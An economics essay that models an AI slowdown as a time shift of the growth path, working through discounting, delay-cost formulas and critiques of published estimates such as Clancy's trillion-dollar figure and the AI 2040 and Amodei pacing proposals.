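# An AI slowdown modelled as a time shift of economic growth

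## What it means to shift a growth path

An economy's output is the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, and its growth path is that output over time. One way to estimate the cost of slowing down artificial intelligence is to treat the slowdown as a time shift of the growth path. The economy still reaches every level of output it would have reached without the slowdown, but some years later. The cost is the goods and services people go without because of the delay.

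If AI progress stops for a year and then resumes, the loss could be a year of waiting, after which life goes on as before, or the world could stay poorer than it would have been. Both answers sound plausible, and a time shift is about the simplest setting in which to compare them.

### The delays proposed in 2026

Two proposals made this a practical question in 2026. On 9 July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, which makes the delay about ten years. In *AI 2040*, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch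 up with the leaders. The authors want time to prepare because they expect the present race to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding power over everyone else. They recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it. In Axios' *First look* at the proposal, Larsen spoke of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The other proposal is shorter and vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He said explicitly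 that pacing does not mean halting. He also named benefits that a delay might postpone, including cures for most major diseases, which he thinks AI could bring within five to ten years, and much faster economic growth. The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quoted the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in support.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still asking for a slower pace. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of building one, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve Anthropic's alignment work, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training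 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The delays under discussion run from six weeks to ten years. A time-shift model estimates only the economic loss from a delay, so any benefit, such as a lower chance of catastrophe, needs a separate estimate.

### Output gap, lag and present value

On a chart with time on the horizontal axis and output on the vertical axis, there are two ways to measure how far the delayed path has fallen behind the original. The vertical distance between the paths at a given date is the output gap, which is how much less the economy produces at that date. (Economists also use "output gap" for a different quantity, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full capacity.) The horizontal distance at a given level of output is the lag, which is how many years later the economy reaches that level.

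Much of the disagreement about a year's delay comes from measuring the gap between the original and delayed growth paths in different directions. Someone who thinks the world merely waits a year is measuring the horizontal gap, which is how much later the delayed path reaches a given level, while someone who thinks the world is poorer ever after is measuring the vertical gap, which is how far the delayed path is below the original on a given date. If the path keeps rising, both are correct, and the only remaining question is how much the vertical gaps add up to.

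Adding up losses from different years requires a rule for comparing them. Economists usually discount later amounts, giving them less weight, at a yearly rate r. With continuous discounting, an amount due in t years counts for e^(−rt) of its face value. At a rate of 5%, a loss of 100 counts as 95 if it falls a year from now, 61 in ten years, and less than 1 in a century. The present value of a stream of losses is the sum of the discounted losses. A loss of 10 a year that never ends has a present value of 10/0.05, or 200. Without discounting, the same stream adds up to infinity, which is why the choice of r matters so much for any lasting loss.

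In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord reviews the usual reasons for discounting future benefits. He accepts two of them for sums of money. Money that arrives early can earn a return, and people who receive money later will probably be richer, so each unit does less for them. Some economists add a plain preference for having good things sooner. Ord disagrees, partly because experiments find people roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to somebody else. Another reason is that nobody may be around to enjoy a later benefit. Ord would account for that by weighing separate futures of different lengths, so he sees no need for a discount rate within any one of them.

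Ord's chapter uses no discounting, because its curve tracks the value of human life as a whole at each moment rather than money. To keep the totals finite, he assumes that the future ends at some date. The mathematics of a shift is the same whether the height of the curve stands for output or for value in Ord's sense, but the appropriate discount rate depends on which one it stands for. A rate that allows for interest and rising incomes suits money but has no obvious place in a sum of wellbeing.

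### The pure time shift

Let y(t) be output on the original path, t years after the pause begins, and let y0 be output at the moment when it begins. A pure time shift of D years replaces y(t) with a delayed path y_D(t):

y_D(t) = y0, for the first D years

y_D(t) = y(t − D), from then on

If the delay D is one year, output in year 5 is what the original path would have given in year 4, and output in year 50 is what it would have given in year 49. The lag grows from zero to D while output is constant, then stays at D permanently, with the path otherwise unchanged.

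Ord defines an "advancement" as a change that moves the whole future trajectory earlier by a small amount of time, δt, so that humanity reaches each level of value that much sooner. A delay of D years is an advancement with δt = −D. Ord adds that small delays are bad in almost exactly the circumstances in which small advancements would be good.

A delay is not an exact mirror image of an advancement, and Ord deals with the difference in a footnote. An advancement removes a piece of the path, so the curve jumps from today's level to the level due a little later. (He presumes that a real advance would climb quickly instead of jumping, and that the difference hardly matters.) A delay leaves a gap of D years between the past, which ends at today's level, and the delayed future. Ord's "most natural answer" is to fill the gap with a flat line at the current level, which is where the D years at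 y0 come from. The flat line is a convention, and a real slowdown could easily involve something else, such as slower growth.

The shifts Ord considers are also much smaller than those in the current proposals. He guesses that advancing all of civilisation by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive, and he expects realistic efforts to achieve days. The definition still works for a D of ten years, but Ord's shortcuts for valuing a small shift do not automatically apply. They also depend on whether the end of the path moves too. Ord likens an advance that brings the end forward to skipping a good early track on an album.

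The length of the delay in a proposal is not enough to determine D. *AI 2040* delays superintelligence by ten years, but the economy keeps growing during that time. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown. According to a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quotes beneath the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, world output grows by "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. That must be a slip for about 200-fold, since the footnote also gives a rise of about 200 times in the average person's real wealth, with little change in population. A 200-fold rise over ten years is growth of about 70% a year. The footnote adds that output would grow even more without the limits on AI and robots, so there is still an output gap, but its size depends on the whole growth path with the limits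 and the whole path without them, not just on the ten-year delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. D would be a little under 0.12 years if the whole world economy moved back by six weeks, but here one company delayed one model. Amodei remarks that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a customer who wants a certain capability may get it from a rival on the original date. The company would then lag by six weeks, and the economy by much less or not at all.

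### Other ways to fall behind

A pure shift is only one of several things that "slower" can mean. The table compares four changes to the path of an invented economy whose output is 100 in year 0 and rises by 10 every year. The shift delays the path by one year. The level loss cuts output by 10% from year 1 onwards. The stretch halves the pace at which the economy develops. In the last column, the economy grows as before until output reaches 150 and then stays there.

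| Year | Original path | Pure shift | Permanent level loss | Stretch | Different destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 99 | 105 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 108 | 110 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 117 | 115 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 130 | 126 | 120 | 140 |
| 8 | 180 | 170 | 162 | 140 | 150 |
| 20 | 300 | 290 | 270 | 200 | 150 |

In year 2 the shifted economy and the stretched economy both produce 110, and the one with the level loss produces 108, so they are hard to tell apart from that year alone. By year 20 the shifted economy produces 290, the stretched economy 200, and the one with the level loss 270. The economy with a different destination looks healthy for the first five years but ends up with the lowest output of all.

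Under the pure shift, output always lags the original path by one year, and the gap is 10 in every year from year 1. In this example, the gap therefore shrinks as a share of original output, from 9% in year 1 to about 3% in year 20.

A permanent level loss keeps output a fixed percentage below the original path. A lasting tax on the use of AI might have this effect if it lowered each year's output by a tenth and changed nothing else. The lag behind the original path then grows over time. In year 20 the economy produces 270, which the original path reached in year 17. This column differs from the pure shift only because the invented economy adds a fixed amount each year. If growth were a steady percentage, a shift and a level loss would be equivalent once the pause was over.

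A stretch slows the economy's pace along its growth path, so it falls further behind every year. At half pace, it is one year behind in year 2 and ten years behind in year 20. Ord describes the reverse case, which he calls a speed-up. A society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101 would achieve in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

A rule in Amodei's November essay resembles a stretch of the growth path more than a shift. According to Lotz, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Because the wait recurs with every such model, the total lag could reach 140 days after ten of them. It would probably be lower, since researchers can keep using older models during each wait.

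A stretch becomes a shift if it is temporary. If the invented economy runs at half pace for two years and then returns to full pace, it produces 105, 110, 120 and 130 in years 1 to 4, which matches the pure shift from year 2 onwards. This matters for Amodei's proposal because a temporary slowdown can leave the same lasting lag as a full stop without output standing still in any year. Similarly, Ord argues that if a faster pace was bound to come eventually, starting it early produces only an advancement. He thinks this was probably true of the agricultural revolution.

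A change of destination alters where the economy ends up. Ord's examples are extinction, the locking in of a society's values at some stage of its development, and a society that could settle into any of several lasting states. The new destination may be better or worse. The case for *AI 2040* rests almost entirely on the hope that a slower route leads somewhere better, but a pure shift assumes that the economy follows the same path to the same place. It therefore cannot show whether the plan is a good idea. It can estimate how much would be lost through the delay, which can then be weighed against one's beliefs about the destination.

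### Three shapes of growth

The invented economy adds the same amount every year, which few forecasts of AI assume. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the yearly additions get larger as the economy does. Logistic growth starts out much like exponential growth but slows as output nears a ceiling, K, which produces an S-shaped curve. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with output, and the formula gives infinite output at a finite date, t*. This is called a finite-time singularity.

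The same shift affects the three growth paths very differently. On an exponential path, the output gap keeps widening but remains a constant share of what output would have been. On a logistic path, both curves approach K, so the gap shrinks towards zero. On a hyperbolic path, the gap grows without limit as t* approaches, because the original curve goes to infinity at t* and the delayed curve does so only D years later.

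## How the cost of a shift is calculated

The cost of a pure time shift is the present value of the gap in output between the original path and the delayed path. Because the delayed path is a flat stretch followed by the original path, this cost can be calculated with a shortcut.

### The general formula

Let Y be the present value of the original path:

Y = ∫ e^(−rt) y(t) dt, from t = 0 onwards

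During the delay the economy produces y0 a year for D years. A stream of y0 a year that never ended would be worth y0/r today. The part of that stream falling after year D would be worth e^(−rD) × y0/r, so the flat stretch on its own is worth (1 − e^(−rD)) × y0/r. From year D the economy follows the original path, with every amount arriving D years late. Lateness multiplies each present value by e^(−rD), so this part is worth e^(−rD) × Y. Subtracting both parts from Y gives the cost:

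cost = (1 − e^(−rD)) × (Y − y0/r)

The term Y − y0/r is the value of all future growth, which is the value of the original path minus the value of output staying at today's level forever. The term 1 − e^(−rD) is the share of that value lost to a delay of length D. At a discount rate of 5%, the share is about 0.6% for a delay of six weeks, 4.9% for a year and 39% for ten years. It approaches 100% as D increases, because an endless delay would keep output at today's level forever.

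The invented economy from the previous section starts at 100 and adds 10 a year. If output rises smoothly and r is 5%, Y is 6,000. Output that stayed at 100 would be worth 2,000, so future growth is worth 4,000. A year's delay costs 4.9% of that, or about 195. Adding up the discounted gaps between the original and delayed paths gives the same answer. The gap grows from 0 to 10 during the first year, which contributes about 5, and then stays at 10 forever, which contributes about 190.

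The formula holds for a path of any shape, as long as Y is finite. If output grows forever at a percentage rate of r or higher, Y is infinite and the formula gives no usable answer. Y can also be infinite if output reaches infinity at a finite date. More generally, Ord points out that exponential discounting keeps totals finite only if something also stops value from growing exponentially. If output is going to fall, Y may be less than y0/r, in which case the cost is negative and a delay is a gain.

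### Short delays and the slope of the path

When rD is small, 1 − e^(−rD) is close to rD, and the formula becomes:

cost ≈ D × (rY − y0)

The quantity rY is the steady yearly income that has the same present value as the whole future income path. For the invented economy it is 300, because 300 a year for ever is worth 6,000 at 5%. A year's delay therefore costs about 300 − 100 = 200, the difference between that steady income and today's income.

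The approximation is about 3% too high for a one-year delay and 5% too high for two years, which is accurate enough for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. For a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040*, it gives 2,000, but the exact figure is about 1,574.

There is a similar approximation for the output gap at a single date:

gap ≈ D × slope of the path

The slope is how fast output is rising, in units per year. The invented economy has a slope of 10, so a one-year delay creates a gap of 10 units. The two approximations are consistent, because the discounted sum of the slopes is exactly rY − y0.

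After the pause, the gap equals D times the average slope over the preceding D years. The approximation uses the slope at one date instead of that average, so it fails when the slope changes a lot within D years. It also overstates the gap early in the pause, before the economy has fallen a full D years behind. Ord uses a related shortcut for the value of a shift, replacing a narrow strip under the curve with a rectangle. He finds it accurate to within 5% for shifts of up to a year, if value changes by less than 5% a year.

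Forecasts of AI-driven growth can be far outside that range. With growth of about 70% a year, as in *AI 2040*, a further one-year delay would open a gap of 41% of output, while the slope approximation gives 53%. For a ten-year delay, the true gap is 99.5% of output, while the approximation gives an impossible 530%. Near a singularity the slope rises without limit, so the approximation eventually fails for any delay, however short.

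### A single jump

The simplest path with something to wait for is one where output stays at y0 until year s and then jumps to K for good. A delay of D years moves the jump to year s + D. The output gap is K − y0 between those two dates and zero at all others, so the discounted cost is:

cost = (K − y0) × e^(−rs) × (1 − e^(−rD))/r

Suppose output jumps from 100 to 200 and a pause delays the jump by a year. The table shows the cost of the delay for an early jump and a late one.

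| Discount rate | Jump due in 5 years | Jump due in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 95 | 60 |
| 3% | 85 | 22 |
| 5% | 76 | 8 |

Without discounting, a one-year delay loses the world one year of the extra 100, no matter when the jump was due. At a 5% discount rate, that lost year costs nearly ten times as much if the jump was due in five years as if it was due in fifty. Two people who agree on the size of the benefit and the length of the delay can therefore disagree widely about the cost if they expect the benefit at different dates.

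The slope approximation is least accurate for a single jump. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the approximation misses the entire loss.

### Paths that settle at a ceiling

For any path that settles at a ceiling K, the cost approaches D × (K − y0) as r falls to zero, however the path gets there. The top row of the table is one example.

The quantity rY is a weighted average of output over all future years, with year t weighted in proportion to e^(−rt). As r falls towards zero, more of the weight goes to distant years, when output is close to K. So rY tends to K, and the short-delay formula D × (rY − y0) tends to D × (K − y0). The same limit holds for a delay of any length, because (1 − e^(−rD))/r tends to D. Ord gets a similar expression by comparing areas under the curve.

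The longer the path takes to reach the ceiling, the lower r must be for the cost to be close to its limit. A rate of 1% is low enough for a jump due in five years, but for one due in fifty years it removes 40% of the cost.

Ramsey (1928) made the same argument in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed a maximum obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called "Bliss", and that saving brings a nation closer to it. John Maynard Keynes showed him a quick way to the answer. Suppose that a nation ought to save £z this year but saves £1 less. It will need an extra 1/z of a year to save the full amount, so it will reach each later stage of its approach to bliss 1/z of a year late. It therefore spends 1/z of a year more at its present rate of enjoyment and 1/z of a year less at bliss. The sacrifice is (bliss − present enjoyment)/z, which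 is D × (K − y0) with D equal to 1/z and enjoyment in place of output.

Setting that sacrifice equal to the enjoyment from spending the extra £1 gives Ramsey's rule for saving. He thought the rule's most remarkable feature was that it does not depend on how capital and labour produce income, except through their effect on how high bliss is. The cost of a delay similarly depends on the height of the ceiling but not on the route to it. Ramsey warned that Keynes's reasoning does not apply when there is discounting. The general formula for the cost of a shift covers that case, with rY replacing K when the delay is short.

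### The same structure in a model of withholding AI

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same calculation to model how to release AI systems. It considers a laboratory with a finished AI model that could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. One option is to give selected defenders the AI model immediately and let everyone else download its weights D years later, in the hope that the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers get a comparable one.

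Society receives benefits of b_P a year before the public release and b_G a year afterwards. Commey also subtracts a charge for each year of waiting, written here as c. Leaving out the terms for harm from attacks and for one-time losses, such as the cost of being unable to recall weights that people have copied, the value of the policy is:

(1 − e^(−rD)) × b_P/r + e^(−rD) × b_G/r − cD

Apart from cD, this is the present value of the delayed path in the general formula, with b_P as y0 and b_G/r as Y. Immediate release would be worth b_G/r, so the cost of waiting is:

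(1 − e^(−rD)) × (b_G − b_P)/r + cD

The wait postpones a single jump in benefits, from b_P to b_G, that would otherwise have happened immediately. Commey's baseline values, which he calls illustrative, are r = 0.35, b_P = 0.17, b_G = 0.34 and c = 0.10, with benefits in arbitrary units. With these values, a one-year wait costs 0.143 in postponed benefits plus a charge of 0.100, which is about two-fifths of the total.

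Whether this counts the postponement twice depends on what c represents. Commey defines it only as a delay cost per year of the window and doesn't say what it consists of. He defines the benefits broadly, to include privacy, competition, local control and more resilient services, so the move from b_P to b_G already covers what the public goes without during the wait. If c represents those same missing benefits, the model counts them twice. But if it represents something else, such as the expense of vetting the selected defenders, it belongs in the sum.

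The definition allows either reading, so it neither establishes double counting nor justifies a separate charge. When the model is used to estimate the cost of a delay, c should be zero unless there is a specific expense for it to cover. Commey's widest sensitivity test includes a charge of zero, but the main one starts at 0.03.

Commey also does not discount the charge, which comes to 0.20 over two years. A cost of 0.10 a year, discounted at the model's own 35% rate, would come to only 0.14. Longer waits therefore have a higher cost than they would if the model discounted all costs at the same rate.

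An earlier model avoids the ambiguity. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also studies giving defenders a head start, and it subtracts "the opportunity cost of delaying the release" from the defenders' welfare. That welfare depends only on the damage that attackers do by exploiting software flaws. It leaves out the everyday benefits of using the AI system, so subtracting the loss from postponing those benefits does not count it twice.

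### Choosing the discount rate

At Commey's discount rate of 35%, a benefit ten years away counts for 3% of its value, compared with 61% at 5%. Whether either rate is suitable depends on whether y(t) measures money or welfare.

Ramsey shows how the discount rates for money and welfare are related. Anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate of r can exchange £1 now for £(1 + r) in a year, so the discount rate for money is the interest rate. In Ramsey's equations, the interest rate equals the rate at which people discount welfare plus the rate at which an extra pound becomes less useful to them as they grow richer.

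Ramsey thought the discount rate for welfare should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Ord agrees. He cites strong moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live, and describes this as the consensus among moral philosophers.

Ord cites the economist Tjalling Koopmans for a mathematical argument against a zero discount rate. Without discounting, the value of an endless future adds up to infinity, so it is hard to say that one future is better than another. According to this argument, a positive rate is necessary whether or not there is a good ethical reason for it.

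Koopmans's objection has less force for the cost of a delay, which is a difference between two paths. If welfare has a ceiling, both paths have infinite totals, but the gaps between them add up to the finite amount D × (K − y0). Ramsey similarly added up how far enjoyment falls short of bliss, instead of enjoyment itself. If welfare has no ceiling, the objection can still apply. In the invented economy, a year's delay loses 10 a year for ever, so the total loss is infinite without discounting.

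Ramsey believed that welfare must have a ceiling, because economic causes alone could never produce more than a finite rate of enjoyment. He illustrated his saving rule with an invented table in which a family with £500 a year enjoys 5 units of utility and a family with £5,000 enjoys 8, which is the ceiling, or "bliss". Suppose a family is about to jump from £500 to £5,000 and has to wait another year. It loses £4,500, or nine times its present income. In welfare it loses 3 units, which is also the difference between living on £150 and living on £500. Both losses are large, but most of the lost money would add little to the family's welfare, since the last £3,000 adds only 1 unit.

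A constant market interest rate is a poor fit for a period of accelerating growth, because the discount rate for money depends on how quickly people are getting richer. Ramsey did argue for a constant rate, but only for welfare, and his reason does not apply to money. He reasoned that if people discounted welfare more heavily over the next fifty years than afterwards, they would disagree with their descendants about how to weigh welfare at the same two future dates.

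Suppose, for example, that the usefulness of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, and that future welfare is not discounted. When incomes grow by 2% a year, the right discount rate for money is then about 2%. If incomes rise 200-fold in a decade, as in *AI 2040*, an extra pound at the end is worth 1/200 of an extra pound at the start, which implies a continuous discount rate of about 53% a year. A constant rate of 5% would value the later pound at 61% of the earlier one, over 120 times what it is worth. If incomes then levelled off, the usefulness of an extra pound would stop falling and the right rate would be zero, so 5% would be too high.

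A market rate from a time of slow growth can therefore greatly overstate what people lose in the years of fastest growth and understate what they lose afterwards. Letting r vary from year to year would help, but the general formula would no longer apply, because it works only if a delay of D years shrinks every later amount by the same factor. Even then, the value of one extra pound is a poor guide to the harm of losing 41% of all output, since each further pound lost hurts more than the one before. It is simpler to convert output into welfare before comparing the paths. The formula then applies with a constant rate, which can be zero if welfare has a ceiling.

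## Why a shift of exponential growth is a permanent percentage loss

Suppose that output grows at a steady rate g, so that y(t) = y0·e^(gt). After a delay of D years, the path becomes:

y_D(t) = y0·e^(g(t − D)) = e^(−gD) × y(t)

The factor e^(−gD) does not depend on t, so output is lower by the same fraction, 1 − e^(−gD), in every year after the pause. With 2% growth and a one-year delay, the fraction is 1.98%. If output starts at 100, the gap is 2.0 in year 1, 5.4 in year 50 and 14.6 in year 100, but it is always 1.98% of the original path.

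On this path, a one-year postponement is therefore the same as a permanent loss of about 2%. Ord notes that an advancement on an exponential path likewise makes every future moment better by the same proportion. Conversely, a permanent loss of a fraction p is a lag of −ln(1 − p)/g years. An economy that permanently loses 10% of its output is 5.3 years behind if it grows at 2% a year, but only about six months behind if it grows at 20%.

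### The cost when growth never stops

With a discount rate of r, output in year t has a present value of y0·e^(−(r − g)t). If r is greater than g, these amounts add up to Y = y0/(r − g). Subtracting y0/r leaves y0·g/(r(r − g)) as the value of future growth, so the general formula gives:

cost = y0 × (1 − e^(−rD)) × g/(r(r − g))

With y0 = 100, g = 2%, r = 3% and a delay of one year, future growth is worth 6,667, and the delay loses 3.0% of it, or about 197. That is nearly two years of present output. The total is this large because the loss continues for ever, and only about 43 of the 197 falls in the first 25 years.

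The table shows how the cost changes with the discount rate when growth is 2%.

| Discount rate | Cost of a one-year delay | Share of the cost after year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 5% |
| 4% | 98 | 14% |
| 3% | 197 | 37% |
| 2.5% | 395 | 61% |
| 2.1% | 1,979 | 91% |

The yearly loss grows at rate g and discounting shrinks it at rate r, so the discounted loss falls at a rate of only r − g. As r approaches g, losses in the distant future count for almost as much as losses in the near future. When the two rates are equal, every year after the pause adds the same discounted loss, and the total is infinite.

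Investors have the same trouble when they use the expression y0/(r − g) to value companies. The Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* calls such valuations fragile, because structural breaks and technological disruptions make it implausible to project steady growth indefinitely. In the table, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2.5% doubles the cost.

### Clancy's trillion dollars

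In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimates what the United States would gain if output per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for one year, with growth then returning to 2%. He compares the economy to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead after going back to the old pace. Clancy works for the Abundance and Growth Fund, a $120 million philanthropic fund that aims to speed up progress. The fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* says that even obsolete technologies are the foundation of later advances, which is a reason to expect such gains to last.

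US output per person is around $90,000 a year, so an extra 0.1% is $90 per person a year, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Over that time the extra income comes to $765 billion.

Clancy then adds the value of better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for decades. If a year of 5% faster progress also raises that gain by 5%, people live an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values this at $1,410 per person, using the US health department's lowest figure for a year of life, $282,000. The health benefit totals $479 billion, which brings the whole benefit to about $1.2 trillion.

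Clancy acknowledges that this calculation takes shortcuts. It ignores population change and people not yet born, holds the gain at $90 a year although it should grow with the economy, and does not discount. His fuller model also gives $1.2 trillion under its default settings. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), the public version of that model, projects both paths over 300 years and measures the gain as the cash that would make people equally well off today. Clancy says in an explainer of the same title that the model discounts at a market interest rate.

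The boost moves growth forward by about 0.05 years, or 18 days, because an economy growing 2% a year takes that long to grow by 0.1%. Clancy's health gain is a shift of the same length, since life expectancy normally takes 0.05 years to rise by 0.005 years. If the cost is proportional to the length of the shift, delaying all American progress by a year would cost about $25 trillion, or roughly four-fifths of a year's output.

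The exponential formula gives a much larger figure for income. At a 3% discount rate, a shift of 0.05 years is worth 10% of a year's output, or about $3.1 trillion, four times Clancy's $765 billion. Clancy ignores discounting and the growth of the $90, but over 25 years these nearly cancel, and including both would give about $680 billion. The rest of the $3.1 trillion comes from the years after that, which his rough calculation leaves out.

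### Krier's argument against a pause

In June 2026 Krier, who works on AI policy, used Clancy's estimate to argue against pausing AI development. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. One year of growth at 2.1% instead of 2% raises output per person permanently, and the gain adds up to roughly a trillion dollars.
2. A pause in AI development would slow growth and so cause a lasting loss of the same kind.
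3. A pause would also prolong absolute poverty and cause needless deaths by delaying medical advances.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to delay the technology should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

Krier does not state the second premise, but Clancy's estimate applies to AI only if that premise holds. Krier also stops short of opposing a pause outright, since he allows that some version of one might be worth considering in some circumstances.

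Krier describes the trillion dollars as the value of higher output, but nearly two-fifths of Clancy's total is the value of longer lives. The $1.2 trillion therefore already includes some of the deaths from delayed medicine, and adding them separately would count them twice. But the estimate covers only Americans, so any effect on poverty elsewhere would be an additional loss.

### How long growth stays exponential

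Krier's first premise requires growth to stay exponential for the whole period over which benefits are counted. Clancy's rough calculation assumes this for 25 years, which is modest for a country that has grown at about 2% a year since the 1950s. Assuming it for 300 years is much bolder, because output per person would rise 380-fold, from $90,000 to about $34 million.

Clancy has doubted that the trend will last so long. His earlier report, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), assumes a 2% chance each year that past trends stop being a useful guide to the future, which gives the trend a 60% chance of lasting 25 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Ignoring any losses after the trend breaks is like adding two percentage points to the discount rate. The loss from a one-year delay in the earlier example then falls from 197 to about 65.

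Clancy attributes 1.6 points of that 2% to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society radically, for example by causing explosive growth. He also assumes that pausing science does not affect the chance of leaving the trend. That may be reasonable for academic science, but it cannot be right for a pause in AI, which would be intended to delay this kind of change. An estimate based on 2% growth measures progress in a world that AI has not yet transformed, so it leaves out the largest change that a pause might postpone, whether good or bad.

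Measuring the loss in welfare instead of money gives the distant future less weight. In the same report, Clancy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income and that a year of healthy life is worth 2 units. A shift of D years then lowers each person's welfare by gD units in every later year, however rich people become. With 2% growth and a one-year delay, the loss is 0.02 units a year, or 1% of the value of a healthy year.

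Welfare in this economy rises by a fixed amount each year, as output did in the invented economy. The total loss is therefore finite at any positive discount rate for welfare, even one below the growth rate of income. At a 2% discount rate, the loss is about half a healthy year per person if the population stays constant. Ord likewise doubts that intrinsic value grows exponentially over very long periods, though output has done so for centuries.

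### How much of the economy a pause would slow

The second premise is harder to defend. Clancy's boost applies to all technological progress, while an AI pause would stop only one part of it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord expects a one-year lead to last if every kind of progress advances together, but he warns that areas left behind could hold back those that advanced alone. Delaying one technology is therefore also different from delaying all progress.

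Even a pause of all science would delay economic growth by much less than the length of the pause. Clancy estimates that stopping science for one year would eventually leave income permanently 0.25% lower. At 2% growth, that is a lag of about six and a half weeks. His estimate is this small because he attributes only about half of American growth to science and technology and expects some growth to continue without new science.

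Suppose AI's contribution to growth disappears for one year and then returns at its old rate, while everything else keeps adding 2 percentage points a year. By the same reasoning, the economy's lag behind its original path is the length of the pause multiplied by the share of growth that normally comes from AI.

| AI's contribution to growth | Total growth | Lasting loss of output | Equivalent shift |
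|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 years |
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2 years |
| 2 points | 4% | 2% | 0.5 years |
| 18 points | 20% | 16.5% | 0.9 years |

The first row reverses Clancy's boost, so his $1.2 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a one-year pause if AI would otherwise have added 0.1 percentage points to American growth and improved health in proportion. Krier does not estimate AI's contribution.

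Evidence about that contribution is mixed. In *Do we need to redirect AI*, Acemoglu (2026) reports that early generative AI cut costs by about 14.4% across a range of tasks, and he thinks the savings are probably larger now. But he finds no matching rise in productivity, and he cites a 2025 study in which 95% of the businesses investing in AI got no return.

These findings describe AI's present contribution to growth. A pause in research would mainly affect the years in which people would have used its results, and AI's share of growth could be much higher by then. A low contribution today therefore does not show that a pause would cause only a small loss of output. The loss also depends on whether AI makes the economy grow faster indefinitely or adds a bounded gain on top of other growth, because the output gap from delaying a bounded gain eventually closes.

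### Whether pausing AI means pausing technology

Opponents of a pause can reply that AI will eventually drive most economic growth, and that stopping it would then be much like stopping technology itself. They compare a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was one technology among many but much of the progress that followed would depend on it.

In slides published by the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek gives a reason to expect this. In the industrial age, people could build more machines, but the supply of workers limited growth. If AI can do the work of people, labour becomes reproducible as well. Machines could then increase growth by making more machines and by improving their own design.

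If this is right, the last row of the table applies, and a one-year pause causes nearly a full one-year shift. But the reply also contradicts Krier's first premise, because an economy that grows by 20% a year is no longer on the 2% path that Clancy used. The exponential formula can't provide a new estimate at ordinary discount rates. With g at 20% and r at 5%, it gives an infinite cost, so any usable estimate has to specify when the fast growth ends. The loss could be far more than $1.2 trillion, but that figure is no longer evidence of the loss's size.

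The reply also depends on what a pause would stop. If governments halted only the training of more capable models, businesses could keep finding uses for existing ones, including in robots, and some AI-driven growth would continue. A limit on the supply of AI chips would have wider effects. Developers train robots partly in computer simulations, so scarce chips would slow robotics too, although a shortage of data from the physical world limits robotics more.

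In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann went further. He argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, nobody could suppress one without ending all technological progress. If so, a permanent ban on AI would either fail or stop all other technology from advancing too. A temporary pause is different, because von Neumann thought that a technology could be kept secret for perhaps five years. Clancy thinks that holding back dangerous technologies for several years while safer ones advance could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

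## Logistic growth toward a ceiling

Growth of 20% a year has to end eventually, and the cost of a delay depends on the level at which growth stops. The logistic formula includes this ceiling, so it gives a finite cost even for growth this fast.

### The logistic curve

The logistic equation is:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/K)

Here k is the steepness of the curve, which is the yearly growth rate while y is far below the ceiling K. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still to be climbed. When y reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k, and at K growth stops. The solution is:

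y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t_m)))

The midpoint, t_m, is the date at which y is half of K. The curve is also steepest there, with a slope of kK/4.

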